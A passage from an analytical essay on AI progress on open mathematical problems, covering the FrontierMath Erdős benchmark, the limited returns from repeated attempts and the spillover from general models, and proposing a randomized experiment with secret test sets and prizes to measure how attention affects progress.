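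The low score on FrontierMath Erdős may not contradict this pattern, even though most of its 68 problems have had a great deal of attention. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, selected them in August 2026 as the most difficult and interesting of the 652 still open there, after people and AI had solved some of the easier famous ones. The benchmark also used a different model from OpenAI's October release and accepted only formal proofs, which can be much harder to write than ordinary ones.

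Bloom's website changed which problems got attention. He and his co-author at Epoch AI write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved earlier were obscure and that mathematicians had forgotten them until the website popularised them. The solutions were simple adaptations of known techniques. These problems may have been solvable for years, and a public list was enough to get somebody to try them.

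The choice of problems can affect the success rate far more than their fame does. OpenAI reported a 45% success rate in an earlier announcement, about five times its rate on the 4,000 problems in October. Tao (2026), a leading mathematician, worries that AI is now using up the supply of good open problems. He compares this to a shortage of drinking water in a country surrounded by ocean, because anyone can invent endless new problems but most would teach nobody anything. If models solve the most tractable problems first, the pace of late 2026 could slow even as the models improve.

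### Whether extra attempts help

The Erdős benchmark also provides some evidence about the returns to effort. The model resolved two conjectures in the official run, which cost about $20,000. The researchers made many more attempts with the same model, some with larger budgets. Across all attempts, it resolved five conjectures at a total cost of over $220,000.

Eleven times the money would have produced 22 results if results rose in proportion to spending, and six or seven if they rose with its square root. The actual figure is slightly lower, though the counts are too small to determine the relationship precisely.

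Repeated attempts at the same conjecture mostly had the same result. The model resolved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four. It tried 56 of the unsolved conjectures two to five times each, and all 172 attempts failed.

This affects how to interpret djbinder's 32%. If each attempt had an independent 9% chance of success, four attempts would give a problem a 31% chance of being solved. But extra attempts add much less when the same model keeps failing at the same problems. A high success rate on famous problems therefore probably requires stronger models, better methods or problems that were easier to begin with, not just repeated attempts.

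### When one model works on everything

Deep Blue could only play chess, so IBM's spending on it did nothing for protein folding. By contrast, OpenAI's October results came from a general model. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that a single agent working from a single prompt produced almost all of them. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost of each result at $100 to $1,000. Hardly any of the 372 problems had a dedicated team of AI researchers.

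General models could make contests matter less. In the earlier example, an unfocused domain got 2 units of effort a year and took 50 years to cross, while a focused one got 20 units and took 5 years. If work on general models adds another 20 units a year to both, the unfocused domain crosses in about 4.5 years and the focused one in 2.5. The gap between them shrinks from tenfold to less than twofold.

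Old crossings would then also mislead by overstating how long AI needs in neglected domains, because those domains used to rely on their own researchers. But the example assumes that general work helps every domain equally, which is plainly false.

The obscure problems that OpenAI's model solved had been neglected individually, but they belong to mathematics, which AI companies have given more attention than almost any other subject, partly because programs can check the answers. Results in one area of mathematics also help directly with others. Leech and colleagues note that one of the most important proofs in the October release relies on two other new results from the same release.

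General models have helped much less with some other kinds of work. Fable 5 did far worse on freelance projects than on mathematics, although AI was improving quickly on freelance projects too.

General models seem to weaken the link between attention to a particular problem and progress on it. But progress in a whole kind of work may still be strongly linked to the attention it gets, because companies decide which kinds of task to train on.

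### What a fair comparison would need

Researchers could test the effect of attention by randomly choosing which domains get it. They would start with a list made for another purpose, such as a government catalogue of job tasks, so that nobody picks domains because AI is about to succeed in them. For each task they would measure beginners and experts under the same conditions and write two sets of test questions.

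They would then publish one set of questions, with a leaderboard, for a random half of the tasks, and nothing for the other half. The second set would stay secret for every task, and they would test the leading models on it every few months. That would separate real improvement from tuning to the published questions. Tasks that AI had not mastered by the end would stay in the analysis, just as medical researchers keep patients who are still alive at the end of a survival study.

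The experiment would need many domains because crossing times vary so much. In AI Impacts' six estimates, a typical domain differs from the average by a factor of almost three. If other domains vary as much, researchers would need about 35 domains in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a twofold difference in crossing time. AI Impacts' six domains are far too few, and all of them were focused to some degree.

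Researchers would also need AI companies' records of the staff time and computing power spent on each kind of task. Without these, they could measure how a public test affects progress, but not how much of the effect comes from extra effort. General models would complicate the results further, because training on the published tasks might also improve performance on the others, making the contests look less effective than they were.

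Mathematicians could run a smaller version much sooner. The website Left to Solve lists 57,410 open problems for people to try with their own AI agents, and keeps a record of failed attempts. It already has Lean statements of 1,939 of the problems, so a program can check any proof. The organisers could choose half of those at random, offer prizes for them and compare how many are solved in each half after a year. If 3% of the problems without prizes were solved and prizes doubled that rate, about 750 problems in each group would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

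They would also have to count the total number of solutions, because agents that work on the prize problems may neglect the others. The prizes would then produce a large difference between the two groups even if mathematicians ended the year with no more theorems than they would have had without them.
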